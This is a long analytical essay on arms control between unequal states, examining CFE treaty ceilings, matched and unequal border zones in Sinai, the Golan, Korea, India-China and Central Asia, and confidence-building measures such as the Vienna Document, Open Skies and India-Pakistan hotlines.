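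The new national ceilings add up to 19,096 tanks for NATO's 19 members, compared with 6,350 for Russia, a ratio of 3 to 1. When Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia joined in 2004, NATO's total rose to about 22,400, or 3.5 times Russia's.

These totals exaggerate NATO's strength, because its members held far fewer weapons than they were entitled to. The United States offered to lower its ceilings by 42 per cent when it held less than half of its old allowance in Europe. The adapted limits for all the parties totalled 145,653 weapons, about 25,000 more than the parties actually held. The new treaty would have reassured Russia about future build-ups, but it would have required few real cuts.

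### Suspension and withdrawal

The adapted treaty never entered into force. Russia ratified it in 2004, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in Istanbul. In December 2007, Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty and stopped exchanging data and accepting inspections.

Russia argued that the West kept an obsolete treaty in place while expanding NATO. The original treaty still grouped several NATO members with Russia. The Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, had no limits because they had never joined the treaty. Russia also objected to American bases in Bulgaria and Romania and to limits on where it could station forces within its borders. It denied that its promises about Georgia and Moldova were a legal condition for ratification.

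Western governments said Russia was breaking a central principle of the adapted treaty, that foreign forces need the consent of the country they are stationed in. Russia had left most of its bases in Georgia by 2007, but it kept troops in the separatist regions of Georgia and Moldova. After its war with Georgia in 2008, it stationed more forces in the Georgian regions. NATO members kept sending Russia data until November 2011.

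Russia was right that the old treaty structure no longer made sense, and the revised treaty would have corrected most of its problems. Russia had fewer than 2,000 troops in Moldova and they posed no threat to NATO, so the alliance gave up a useful agreement over an issue of little military importance. But Moldova and Georgia had good reason to insist on consent to foreign troops on their territory, and a treaty that overlooked it would have done little for the countries most exposed to Russian forces.

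Russia left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe completely on 7 November 2023, in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It blamed NATO's expansion, including Finland's entry that April. NATO members responded by suspending the treaty. The numerical limits would not have prevented the invasion. When it began, Russia had about 3,000 tanks in active service nationwide, less than half of what the adapted treaty allowed it in Europe alone. The ceilings were meant to prevent a surprise attack on all of Western Europe, and an army far below them could still invade a neighbour.

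### What the Soviet Union got for its larger cuts

Lippert names three conditions that make a stronger party willing to give up some of its lead: a shortage of money, fairly good relations between the main powers, and a military balance that the stronger party considers unstable. Of the seven agreements in the study that changed the military balance, four met all three conditions. The Soviet Union of 1990 fits them well, since its economy was shrinking, Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and Soviet planners feared a new generation of accurate American weapons.

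The Soviet Union was also losing the ability to keep its forces in Eastern Europe. Before the CFE treaty was signed, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had arranged for Soviet troops to leave, and East Germany had ceased to exist. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that skilled bargaining can persuade a stronger party to accept parity. It is better evidence that equal ceilings can make cuts permanent when that party has already decided on them or can no longer avoid them.

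In return, the Soviet Union got a treaty that capped the forces of a richer alliance that could have outbuilt it. Germany promised to limit its armed forces to 370,000 troops after reunification. It also agreed to pay 12 billion marks towards the cost of withdrawing and rehousing Soviet soldiers, and to lend another 3 billion without interest.

In the nuclear talks of the 1970s, the Soviet Union had been under less pressure and conceded much less. It gained formal recognition as America's equal, kept its heavy missiles, and would have had to cut its total of missiles and bombers by only 10 per cent under SALT II. American negotiators asked for equal throw-weight as early as November 1972, but the Soviet Union refused for years. It accepted the 46 per cent cut in throw-weight under START I five months before it collapsed.

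## Adjusting for geography: zones, distances and border limits

The flank limits in the 1990 treaty controlled where weapons stood as well as how many there were. Agreements on tense borders often deal mainly with location, keeping armies a certain distance apart or allowing only light forces near the line. A rule that each side withdraws 20 kilometres can affect the two sides unequally, depending on what lies behind each army.

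### What a 20-kilometre withdrawal costs

Suppose country A's capital is 600 kilometres from its border with B, and B's capital is 60 kilometres from the same border. If both armies withdraw 20 kilometres, A gives up about 3 per cent of the ground in front of its capital and B gives up a third. If A then breaks the agreement and crosses the empty strip, B has 40 kilometres left in which to stop it, whereas A would have 580 if B did the same. B has less strategic depth, meaning less distance between its border and what it must protect, and so has less time and room to respond.

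B still gains time from the withdrawal, because A's tanks now start 40 kilometres from B's army and need two hours to reach it at 20 kilometres an hour. Whether that time is worth the lost ground depends on what B can do with it. B would do better if each army withdrew by 10 per cent of its country's depth. A would move back 60 kilometres and B 6, leaving the armies 66 kilometres apart and B with 54 kilometres to defend.

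Distance is also a poor measure of how quickly an army can return. The return time is the time needed to get ready plus the distance divided by the speed of travel. If A has a paved road and moves at 40 kilometres an hour, while B has a mountain track and moves at 10, a 20-kilometre withdrawal lets A travel back in half an hour and B in two hours. A could use the extra 90 minutes to occupy the best ground, and B would then have to attack prepared defenders. For both to travel back in two hours, A would have to withdraw 80 kilometres.

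If B also needs six hours to assemble its crews, its total rises to eight hours, and A would have to withdraw 320 kilometres to match it. No government is likely to accept that. Equal times are a better military standard than equal distances, but times are harder to measure, and new roads change them.

### The matched zones of 1974

When the war of October 1973 ended, Egyptian and Israeli troops faced each other on both sides of the Suez Canal. The agreement of January 1974 (reprinted in Stein 2025) separated them with three strips of land east of the canal. UN troops held the middle strip, and each army could keep a limited force in the strip on its own side. Each strip was 6 to 10 kilometres wide, according to *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998).

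Each army could have 7,000 troops and 30 tanks in its strip. The CIA's *Implications of New Disengagement Lines in the Sinai* (1975) gives the artillery limit as 36 guns. Vannoni gives 72, which may be the total for both sides.

The same limits required very different changes from the two sides. Egypt had five divisions east of the canal, according to an Israeli briefing for Henry Kissinger, and had to take most of those troops back across it. A year later the CIA estimated that Egypt had at least 90,000 men just west of the canal. Israel had only about 500 in its limited strip, 7 per cent of its allowance, and 6,000 in a wider area behind it. Israel relied on reservists who needed time to mobilise, so it benefited from a limit on the standing force facing it even though it barely used its own allowance. The canal also helped Israel, because the main Egyptian army would have had to cross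 it again.

Israel presented the limits as fair because they were identical. According to the American record of a meeting that January, Yigal Allon, Israel's deputy prime minister, told Kissinger, "Whatever limits we ask, we accept for ourselves." Kissinger answered, "But they don't accept symmetry." All three strips were in Egypt, so Egypt was being asked to limit its army on its own territory while Israel accepted limits on land it occupied. Kissinger thought President Anwar Sadat could defend the limits only by presenting them together with the recovery of territory.

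Terrain mattered more than the width of the strips. Large mechanised forces crossing Sinai mostly had to use the Giddi and Mitla passes, which cut through a ridge about 30 kilometres from the canal. Tanks can cross some open desert, but the trucks that supply them need solid ground and roads. The 1974 agreement put the rear edge of the strip where Israel's forces were limited at the western foot of the ridge, so Israel gave up desert but kept the passes.

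Israel gave up the passes in a second agreement in 1975, in return for American monitoring. American staff watched the approaches with ground sensors, while Israel kept an intelligence station nearby and Egypt built its own. In almost four years the Americans reported 90 violations, all minor. They attributed 67 to Israel and 2 to Egypt, and could not attribute the rest. The sensors partly made up for the warning time that Israel lost by leaving the high ground.

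### Sinai and zone D

The 1979 peace treaty returned all of Sinai to Egypt and divided the border region into four zones. The limits below come from the UN's text of the *Peace Treaty between Israel and Egypt* (1979). The widths are approximate and apply to northern Sinai.

| Zone | Location | Width | Soldiers | Tanks | Artillery | Armoured personnel vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Egypt, beside the canal | 50–60 km | 22,000 | 230 | 126 | 480 |
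| B | Egypt, central Sinai | About 110 km | 4,000 border troops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Egypt, beside the border | 20–40 km | None, only police and peacekeepers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Israel, beside the border | 3–4 km | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

Egypt may keep 26,000 soldiers and 230 tanks in Sinai, while Israel may keep only 4,000 soldiers and no tanks in zone D, on its side of the border. But the Israeli limits end 3 or 4 kilometres from the border, and beyond that Israel can station as much of its army as it likes. Egypt's tanks have to stay about 140 kilometres from the border. At 20 kilometres an hour, they would need seven hours to reach it, while Israeli tanks would need about ten minutes.

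Zones of equal width would have been impossible for Egypt and Israel, because northern Sinai is about 200 kilometres across and a zone that deep on the Israeli side would run past Tel Aviv and almost to Lebanon. Egypt's main cities are west of the Suez Canal, so Egypt could leave most of Sinai lightly defended without exposing them.

*Israel's Sinai Dilemma* (Turjeman, 2018) explains that Israel gained security because any large Egyptian force entering the restricted area would be a clear warning, and its long supply lines would be exposed to Israeli aircraft. Turjeman, a former head of Israel's southern command, adds that the arrangement let Israel reduce its army and its defence spending relative to the economy. Egypt also gained militarily, since Israel's army moved from positions just east of the passes to a border about 200 kilometres from the canal. The disadvantage for Egypt was that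 Israel could probably retake eastern Sinai before Egypt's main forces arrived.

Zone D does much less to prevent an attack. Ten minutes is too little warning to be useful, and Israeli artillery behind the zone can still fire into Sinai. But the zone keeps heavy weapons away from the border, which lowers the risk of a local clash, and observers would notice tanks moving in.

Zone D's role in making the treaty equitable is clearer. The treaty provides for security "on the basis of reciprocity", with limited-force zones in both countries. Israel may have four battalions and 4,000 soldiers in zone D, the same numbers that Egypt may have in zone B. The arrangement also puts international observers on Israeli territory. Egypt's government could therefore say that both countries had accepted limits and inspection, even though the Egyptian zones cover about 60,000 square kilometres and the Israeli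 one covers less than 1,000.

### Exceptions and disputes in Sinai

The treaty lets the two countries change these limits by agreement. They have done so often, because the original rules assumed that the danger in Sinai would come from the Egyptian army. According to Stratfor's *Military Zones in the Sinai Peninsula* (2012), Israel agreed to 750 Egyptian border guards in 2005, when it withdrew from Gaza, and to about 3,500 troops in zone C in 2011. After an Islamist insurgency grew in 2013, Israel agreed to Egypt's request for many more troops and as many as 200 extra tanks.

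The Washington Institute's *Improving Egypt-Israel Relations in the Shadow of Gaza*, written in September 2024, puts Egyptian forces in Sinai at 45,000 to 66,000, which is 1.7 to 2.5 times the original limit. It also lists construction that it says Israel never approved, including three airfields, an underground operations centre and a naval base. The paper notes that Israel also broke the limits, by sending tanks into zone D during its attack on Rafah in May 2024. One of the two writers is a former head of strategic planning in the Israeli army, so the list of Egyptian violations reflects Israeli concerns.

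The dispute became more public in 2025. That September, Israel reportedly asked the United States to press Egypt to reduce its forces and stop building military facilities in Sinai. Egypt replied that its troops were there to protect the border and that it had coordinated their deployment with the other parties to the treaty.

Extra infantry and light vehicles help against insurgents and pose little danger to Israel. Airfields with hardened shelters are more worrying, because they would shorten the time Egypt needs to bring heavy forces forward in a war. They are also harder to remove than a brigade that came for a fixed period. The exceptions kept the 1979 treaty workable when a threat arose nobody had planned for, but repeated extensions made it less clear which forces Egypt would eventually have to withdraw.

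### Matched zones on the Golan

Israel and Syria made their own agreement in May 1974, after fighting on the Golan Heights, a plateau that Israel had captured in 1967. UN troops took over a strip about 75 kilometres long, which is 10 kilometres wide in some places and only a few hundred metres in others. The limits on either side of it are identical:

| Distance from the UN strip | Limit for each side |
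|---|---|
| 0–10 km | 6,000 soldiers, 75 tanks and 36 short-range guns |
| 10–20 km | 450 tanks and 162 guns with a range of up to 20 km |
| 0–25 km | No anti-aircraft missiles |

Matching limits made more sense on the Golan Heights than in Sinai because neither country had much room to pull back. The plateau behind the Israeli line is about 20 kilometres wide, with Israeli towns in the valley below. Damascus is about 60 kilometres from Quneitra, a ruined town inside the UN strip. Neither country could move its main army far back without exposing the towns or Damascus, so the agreement relied on graduated limits close to the line. Israel kept one advantage, an observation post on Mount Hermon that overlooks the approaches to Damascus.

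The arrangement kept the front quiet for almost four decades, although Israel and Syria never made peace. Other factors probably contributed. Syria had little chance of winning a war without Egypt, and both governments could fight through allies in Lebanon instead.

Israel moved troops into the UN strip in December 2024, when Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and argued that the agreement no longer worked because the Syrian army had left its positions. In 2025 it reportedly proposed a new arrangement based on the Sinai treaty. Under this proposal, Syria would accept demilitarised zones and a ban on military aircraft across the area between Damascus and the Israeli border, while Israel offered no comparable limits. Syria asked for a return to the 1974 lines.

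The Sinai treaty is a weak precedent for the proposed restrictions on Syria, which would begin on the outskirts of its capital. Egypt gave up the right to station heavy forces in a desert, and Cairo is more than 100 kilometres west of the Suez Canal. Israel is reasonably concerned about armed groups near its border, but addressing that concern does not require Syria to leave the approaches to Damascus open to a much stronger army.

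### India and China: equal security on unequal ground

India and China have never agreed on their border. The Line of Actual Control separates their armies and is supposed to follow the ground each side holds, but the two countries disagree about where it runs. In 1993 they agreed to reduce their forces along it according to the principle of "mutual and equal security". *Off Ramps from Confrontation in Southern Asia* (Krepon, Wheeler and Dowling, 2019) suggests that this principle could slow the line's militarisation.

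A second agreement, in November 1996, set out how to apply the principle. The two countries would set ceilings on troops, tanks, artillery and missiles in agreed zones along the line. They would take account of the terrain, roads and other infrastructure, and the time each side needed to bring in or withdraw troops and weapons. The agreement therefore recognised that equal security might require unequal numbers or distances.

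These factors mostly supported an Indian claim to compensation. China's side is largely high plateau, where roads run close to the line. Many Indian units must climb from the plains through steep valleys, and soldiers need days to adapt to the altitude. China could answer that its main reserves are much farther away, and that its aircraft carry less when they take off from high airfields in Tibet. The agreement listed the factors without weighting them, so each government could stress the ones that helped it.

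The two countries never set the ceilings because they first needed a common understanding of where the line ran, and China lost interest in exchanging maps. Krepon and colleagues report that the number of disputed stretches had risen from 8 to 20 by 2019. The 1996 agreement worked better where it set the same simple distances for both sides, such as a rule that combat aircraft should stay 10 kilometres from the line.

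China later favoured a freeze on military construction near the line. The freeze would have applied to both countries, but it would have made China's lead permanent, because India began to approve a major programme of border roads only in 2006, years after China started building. By contrast, the Pacific fortification freeze of 1922 gave some protection to the party with the smaller fleet.

### Buffer zones after 2020

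In June 2020 a fight in the Galwan Valley killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. Over the next two years the two armies pulled back from several standoff points and left buffer zones of roughly 3 to 10 kilometres that neither side would patrol.

Whether a withdrawal looks equal can depend on the choice of baseline, as it did at Pangong Lake. Mountain spurs on the north shore, called fingers, are numbered from west to east. India claimed the ground as far east as Finger 8, and China claimed it as far west as Finger 4. In 2020 Chinese troops occupied the area up to Finger 4. In February 2021 they moved back east of Finger 8, about 8 kilometres away, and Indian troops returned to a base near Finger 3.

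China withdrew farther from its 2020 positions than India did from its own. But the whole buffer lay on land that India claimed, and Indian soldiers could no longer patrol to Finger 8 as they had before the crisis. India also gave up heights it had seized south of the lake in August 2020, which overlooked Chinese positions. Indian critics therefore saw the agreement as a loss for India, even though it required both armies to step back.

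The buffers served a military purpose by keeping soldiers apart so that they could not start a fight. They also benefited the side that had moved forward first, because equal withdrawals by both sides from their new positions do not restore the old ones. A party that expects equal withdrawals has a reason to advance before negotiations begin, just as a party facing a percentage cut has a reason to inflate its baseline.

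In October 2024 the two countries agreed on patrols in the remaining disputed areas (Vision IAS, *India and China reach agreement on patrolling arrangements*, 2024). Soldiers could then resume patrols at Depsang and Demchok, but the earlier buffers and tens of thousands of extra troops on each side stayed in place. Sending those troops home would again raise the problem of return times. If both armies withdrew 100 kilometres and could travel back at 40 kilometres an hour on the Chinese side and 15 on the Indian side, the Chinese troops could return in two and a half hours and the Indian troops in almost seven.

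### Eleven guard posts each in Korea

North and South Korea signed a military agreement in September 2018 to reduce the risk of clashes along their border. North Korea had about 160 guard posts in the demilitarised zone, a strip 4 kilometres wide that has separated the countries since 1953, and South Korea had about 60. Each country closed 11 of its posts, demolishing ten and keeping one, without weapons, for its historical value.

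| | North Korea | South Korea | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts before | 160 | 60 | 2.7 |
| Posts removed | 11 | 11 | |
| Share removed | 7% | 18% | |
| Posts left | 149 | 49 | 3.0 |

The agreement had each side remove 11 posts, so the gap stayed at 100 and the ratio of Northern to Southern posts rose. An equal percentage cut would have required the North to remove 29 posts when the South removed 11. Critics in South Korea used these figures to argue that the exchange was unfair.

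The total number of posts on each side is a poor guide to the withdrawal's military effect. North and South Korea chose posts that stood within about a kilometre of each other, where a stray shot could start an exchange of fire. Removing both posts in such a pair ends that danger, and the number of posts elsewhere hardly affects it. South Korea could also watch much of the border with cameras and sensors. If the two countries had gone on to remove every post, as they intended, the North would have given up 100 more than the South.

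The no-fly zones raised a more serious objection. Both countries had to keep fixed-wing aircraft 20 kilometres from the border in the west and 40 kilometres in the east, with shorter distances for drones and helicopters. The South depended much more on aircraft to watch the other side. Seoul is about 40 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery, while Pyongyang is about 150 kilometres away. Keeping drones back made it harder for South Korean units to see that artillery.

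Supporters replied that satellites and high-flying aircraft could still observe the North from outside the zone, and that the ban also kept North Korean planes away from Seoul. The point about observation is strong for large preparations, which take days, but weaker for artillery that can leave a tunnel and fire within minutes. The identical distances probably reduced accidents but made the South lose more information than the North.

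A similar argument arose over a ban on firing exercises in the Yellow Sea. The restricted area stretched about 85 kilometres south of the disputed sea boundary but only 50 kilometres north of it, so the South had given up more by that measure. South Korea's defence ministry answered that the area covered about 270 kilometres of North Korean coast and less than 100 kilometres of South Korean coast.

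The agreement broke down in stages. South Korea suspended the no-fly zones in November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite. North Korea then abandoned the whole agreement and began rebuilding its guard posts. South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024, after the North sent balloons full of rubbish across the border. President Lee Jae-myung promised in August 2025 to restore the agreement step by step, but North Korea rejected his approaches that summer. Unequal distances did not cause the collapse, although the no-fly zones were the first part the South wanted to drop.

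### The 1997 border agreement

In April 1997 China signed an agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, which run for more than 7,000 kilometres. China was one side and the four former Soviet states were the other. The negotiations had taken seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997).

The width of the zone mattered from the start. The Soviet planning document *Internal Soviet guide planned Sino-Soviet border security negotiations 1990* (University of Maryland Digital Archive) noted that China had repeatedly brought up zones of 100 to 200 kilometres. Moscow preferred to exchange information on whole military districts, which extended much farther from the border. Many Russian bases, towns and railways in the Far East are close to China, so a narrow zone would cover a large part of Russia's forces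 there while leaving out Chinese troops farther inland.

Russia could not easily have withdrawn 100 kilometres. Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, two of its main eastern cities, are both inside the zone, and the agreement made special provision for them. As FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas* explains, the parties avoided creating an empty belt and let troops stay where they were, under a ceiling. These are the limits for each side in the text printed in zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*:

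| | Total for each side | Eastern section | Western section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops, excluding border guards | 130,400 | 119,400 | 11,000 |
| Tanks | 3,900 | 3,810 | 90 |
| Armoured vehicles | 5,890 | 5,670 | 220 |
| Artillery pieces | 4,540 | 4,510 | 30 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 290 | 0 |

Both sides have the same ceilings, but these vary greatly along the border. Almost all of the allowance is in the east, where Russia and China had their main forces. The low western limits helped the Central Asian states, which could never have matched China's army. China may keep only 90 tanks within 100 kilometres of the western section, so a larger attacking force would first have to cross at least that distance in view of inspectors and satellites. But the agreement does not limit what China keeps beyond the zone, and Business Standard (1997) reported that it also left out strategic missiles,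 long-range aircraft and navies.

The agreement is still in force. CentralasianLIGHT's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025) cites a Russian embassy statement that all five countries remain below their limits and that inspections are on schedule. The limits have not been seriously tested, because Russia and China became close partners and Russia has sent many of its eastern units to Ukraine. FAS reports that the agreement was expected to cut Russian forces in the zone by only 15 per cent, so it mostly confirmed a reduction in tension that had already begun.

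### When matched distances worked

Matched distances lasted longest on the Golan and on China's northern border. Israel and Syria remained enemies, so friendly relations cannot be the whole explanation. In both cases the limits began from a line that soldiers could find on a map, and neither side had to move its main defences behind the places it most needed to protect. The Golan agreement avoided this by allowing more weapons farther from the line, and the 1997 border agreement by capping forces inside the zone instead of emptying it.

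Matched distances are also easier to justify when the aim is to prevent accidents. Two patrols 3 kilometres apart are less likely to start shooting, whichever country gave up more ground. If the aim is to prevent an invasion, the parties need to compare how long each army would take to return and how much ground each could safely lose in the meantime. Egypt and Israel accepted very unequal zones for this reason. India and China agreed to make the same comparison in 1996, but they could not settle where to start measuring because they had no agreed line.

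## Confidence-building measures and inspections: the same duties or scaled ones

Countries that will not cut their forces or move them back may still agree to announce exercises and admit each other's inspectors. Differences in size matter here too, because three inspections a year could cover every base in a small country but hardly any in a large one.

### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures for Europe and Central Asia, adopted as a political commitment, not a treaty. Governments first adopted it in 1990 and last updated it in 2011, according to the OSCE. The rules below come from the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999), and the 2011 version kept them.

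| Duty | When it applies, or how often | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Announce an exercise 42 days ahead | At 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Same for all |
| Invite foreign observers | At 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Same for all |
| Limit very large exercises | One in three years above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks | Same for all |
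| Accept inspections | Up to three a year | Same for all |
| Accept evaluation visits | One a year for every 60 units or part of 60, up to 15 | Scaled |

In an inspection, up to four officers spend as long as 48 hours in an area where they suspect a large exercise. In an evaluation visit, a team spends a day checking whether a unit, such as a brigade or regiment, matches what its government reported. A country with 600 units must accept ten evaluation visits a year, and a country with six units must accept one. The small country still reveals a larger share of its units, a sixth compared with a sixtieth.

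The equal threshold for announcing exercises, 9,000 troops, mostly reveals what large armies are doing. Ireland's whole army is smaller than that, so all of it could train together unannounced. The equal threshold makes military sense if the danger is a big attack disguised as an exercise, but it works less well for a small country beside a large one. Russia could hold an unannounced exercise near Estonia with 8,900 troops, which is more than Estonia has in its full-time forces.

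Scaling the threshold to each army's size would make this worse. If every country had to announce exercises involving more than 5 per cent of its troops, an army of 600,000 could train with 30,000 without announcing it, while an army of 10,000 would have to announce any exercise involving more than 500. A lower threshold near borders would help small neighbours more, and the Vienna Document encourages governments to agree on one voluntarily.

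Governments also have a reason to stay just below a fixed threshold. Russia and Belarus put their joint Zapad exercise in 2017 at 12,700 troops, 300 below the number that requires observers, and several Western governments thought the real total was much higher. The exception for surprise exercises is a larger gap in the rules. A government need not report one until its troops start moving, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. In February 2014, Russia held a surprise exercise that it said involved 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea.

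The area covered also favours the largest countries. The United States and Canada take part but have no territory in Europe, so inspectors can visit American units in Germany but not in Texas. Russia's territory east of the Urals, about three-quarters of the country, is also outside the area. By contrast, all of Poland is open to inspection. Only the duty to report defence plans and budgets applies to a country's forces wherever they are.

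Any participating country can ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other must reply within 48 hours. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* notes that many countries tried to use this procedure in 2021, when Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. Russia refused to attend the meeting Ukraine requested that April. Different thresholds would not have helped, because everyone could already see the troops and the dispute was about what Russia meant to do with them.

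### Inspections in the conventional forces treaty

The 1990 treaty limiting NATO and Warsaw Pact weapons scaled its inspections more fully. It based them on each country's number of "objects of verification", meaning units, depots, airfields and other places that held weapons limited by the treaty. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each country to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of its objects in the first 120 days, 10 per cent a year while it made its cuts, 20 per cent in the next 120 days, and 15 per cent a year after that. Every country had to accept at least one inspection a year.

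In February 1991 the Soviet Union declared 910 objects and Luxembourg declared two, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. At 15 per cent of declared objects, the Soviet Union would have to accept about 137 inspections a year. Luxembourg's share would be less than one, so the minimum of one inspection applied, and inspectors could see half of its sites each year.

Scaling the number of inspections has a clear military purpose because inspectors see only a sample of sites. Suppose the Soviet Union hid extra weapons at 10 of its 910 sites, and inspectors chose sites at random. With 137 inspections, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. If every country had an equal quota of three, that chance would fall to about 3 per cent, although three inspections would be enough for inspectors to see everything in Luxembourg.

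The two alliances disagreed about how to calculate inspection quotas, and the choice of method decided which of them would receive more inspections. NATO wanted to base quotas on a country's area and the number of weapons it kept there, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to count units, storage sites and training camps. SIPRI cites independent estimates that NATO's formula would have meant about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. The final rule was closer to the Pact's proposal. With 1,899 objects in NATO countries and 1,507 in the East, a 15 per cent quota allowed about 285 inspections in the West and 226 in the East.

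The Soviet Union also shrank its baseline when it moved weapons east of the Urals, because the units that had held them no longer counted. The number of Soviet objects fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, according to an account from the Federation of American Scientists. With inspections set at 20 per cent of objects, a fall from 1,500 to 910 would reduce the inspections in the first 120 days from 300 to 182.

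### Observation flights under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which 24 countries signed in March 1992, lets members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory. It covers all of the United States and Russia, including the parts that the Vienna Document leaves out. The flight quotas below are from the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*.

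| Country | Flights it had to accept each year | Territory per flight (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 230,000 |
| Russia and Belarus together | 42 | 410,000 |
| Canada | 12 | 830,000 |
| Germany | 12 | 30,000 |
| Portugal | 2 | 46,000 |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the quotas as based loosely on territory. Canada, for example, has the same quota as Germany although it is almost 30 times as large. Military importance evidently counted as well. The United States and Russia also got equal quotas, although Russia and Belarus together are much larger than the United States. This suited two powers that wanted to be seen as equals.

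Each country may make as many flights as it has to accept, but the numbers are not equal between every pair of countries. In the first distribution, the United States could make eight flights over Russia and Belarus, which could make only four over the United States. The totals nearly balanced between groups, as NATO's members could make 27 flights over Russia and Belarus, which could make 26 over NATO's members.

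Open Skies flights added little to what American satellites could see. They were more useful to countries without good satellites, which could use them to collect their own pictures. They also made the arrangement fairer, because Russian crews could photograph American bases in return. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights. Russia could then no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. Russia left in December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*.

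### India and Pakistan: different sizes and depths

India has nearly six times Pakistan's population and spends roughly eight times as much on defence. It has about 1.5 million active troops and Pakistan about 650,000, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Their nuclear arsenals are much closer in size, at somewhat under 200 warheads each.

Pakistan also has less strategic depth. Lahore, its second-largest city, is about 25 kilometres from the Indian border. Islamabad is less than 100 kilometres from the Line of Control, which separates the two armies in disputed Kashmir. New Delhi is more than 300 kilometres from Pakistan. India has exposed cities too, such as Amritsar, but a 50-kilometre advance would threaten Pakistan far more than an equal advance would threaten India.

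Feroz Khan (2010), in *Prospects for Indian and Pakistani Arms Control and Confidence-Building Measures*, argues that India prefers measures that cover only nuclear weapons because these leave its conventional lead intact, while Pakistan regards nuclear measures as meaningless unless India also restrains its conventional forces. Khan is a retired Pakistani brigadier who took part in the talks, so his account is informed about Pakistan's position but less reliable on India's motives.

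### Warnings on equal terms

The measures India and Pakistan have adopted mostly impose identical duties. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) sets out the main nuclear ones.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every 1 January since 1992, through several crises. In the 1980s Pakistan feared a surprise attack on its nuclear sites more than India did, so the identical promise reassured it more. The lists now have little military value because they are probably incomplete, but exchanging them lets each government repeat the promise every year on the same terms as the other.

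A 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan requires each country to give at least three days' notice before the launch period for a ballistic missile test. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border or the Line of Control, and impact areas at least 70 kilometres away. Both countries benefit whatever their size, since neither wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. But the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and India did not give notice of a submarine-launched ballistic missile test in 2016.

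Hotlines connect the two countries' directors of military operations, their foreign secretaries and their maritime security agencies. A 2007 agreement also requires each country to report a nuclear weapons accident immediately if it could spread radiation or create a risk of nuclear war. No such accident has happened, so this requirement is untested.

### What the measures did in crises

The hotlines have a poor record of preventing crises. Khan found that they helped after the 1999 Kargil conflict in Kashmir, but not during it. The Stimson Center knows of no crisis in which the foreign secretaries used theirs. When India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, the Indian foreign secretary did not call to explain. The missile did little damage, but a similar silence during a crisis could have been very dangerous.

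The military hotline was more useful in February 2021, when the two directors of military operations agreed to observe a ceasefire along the Line of Control. Firing there almost stopped for four years. The hotline made the agreement easier to reach, but both governments also wanted a quieter border at the time.

The effect of the missile notices is harder to judge. In the standoff of 2001–02, before the agreement, Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession after India moved its main attack forces towards the border. According to the Stimson Center, neither country tested missiles after the Mumbai terrorist attacks of 2008 or the air strikes of 2019, although it warns against attributing this entirely to the agreement. But Pakistan tested a ballistic missile on 3 May 2025, during a new crisis.

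The crisis had begun on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people, mostly Indian tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck sites that it said militants used, and four days of air combat, shelling, and missile and drone attacks followed. India's director of military operations later said that Pakistan had rebuffed an approach after the first strikes. On 10 May Pakistan's director called his Indian counterpart on the hotline, and they agreed to stop fighting. American officials had also been pressing both governments, so the hotline was probably not the reason for the ceasefire.

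The confidence-building measures between India and Pakistan could do little to prevent the fighting in May 2025. Notices and hotlines help when a government might misread an accident or a test, but both governments intended to fire. India used cruise missiles, aircraft and drones, and no agreement required it to give notice of an attack. The two countries' promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations apparently held, and they exchanged lists of those installations again the following January.

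### Pakistan's strategic restraint regime

Pakistan proposed much broader limits in September 1998, four months after it and India tested nuclear weapons. American negotiators had suggested that each country keep its warheads away from its missiles and aircraft and declare which squadrons had no nuclear role. Khan, who was responsible for Pakistan's counterproposal, argues that these identical duties would have weakened Pakistan more than India, because Pakistan's deterrent depended on uncertainty about what it could launch. Without that uncertainty, India could have fought a conventional war more safely.

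Pakistan's alternative, the strategic restraint regime, offered to keep nuclear weapons undeployed if the two countries also resolved their conflicts and restrained their conventional forces. It also proposed limits on missile ranges and payloads, and a ban on missile defences and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The conventional part had three elements:

- Each country would identify its offensive forces and where they were based.
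- Both would create low-force zones near the border, with only defensive garrisons of an agreed size.
- Over the long term, as relations improved, both would cut their forces in equal proportions.

The cuts that Pakistan called "mutually balanced" were equal in proportion, so they would have preserved India's lead rather than created parity. The low-force zones would have helped Pakistan more, by giving it more warning of an armoured attack on cities close to the border.

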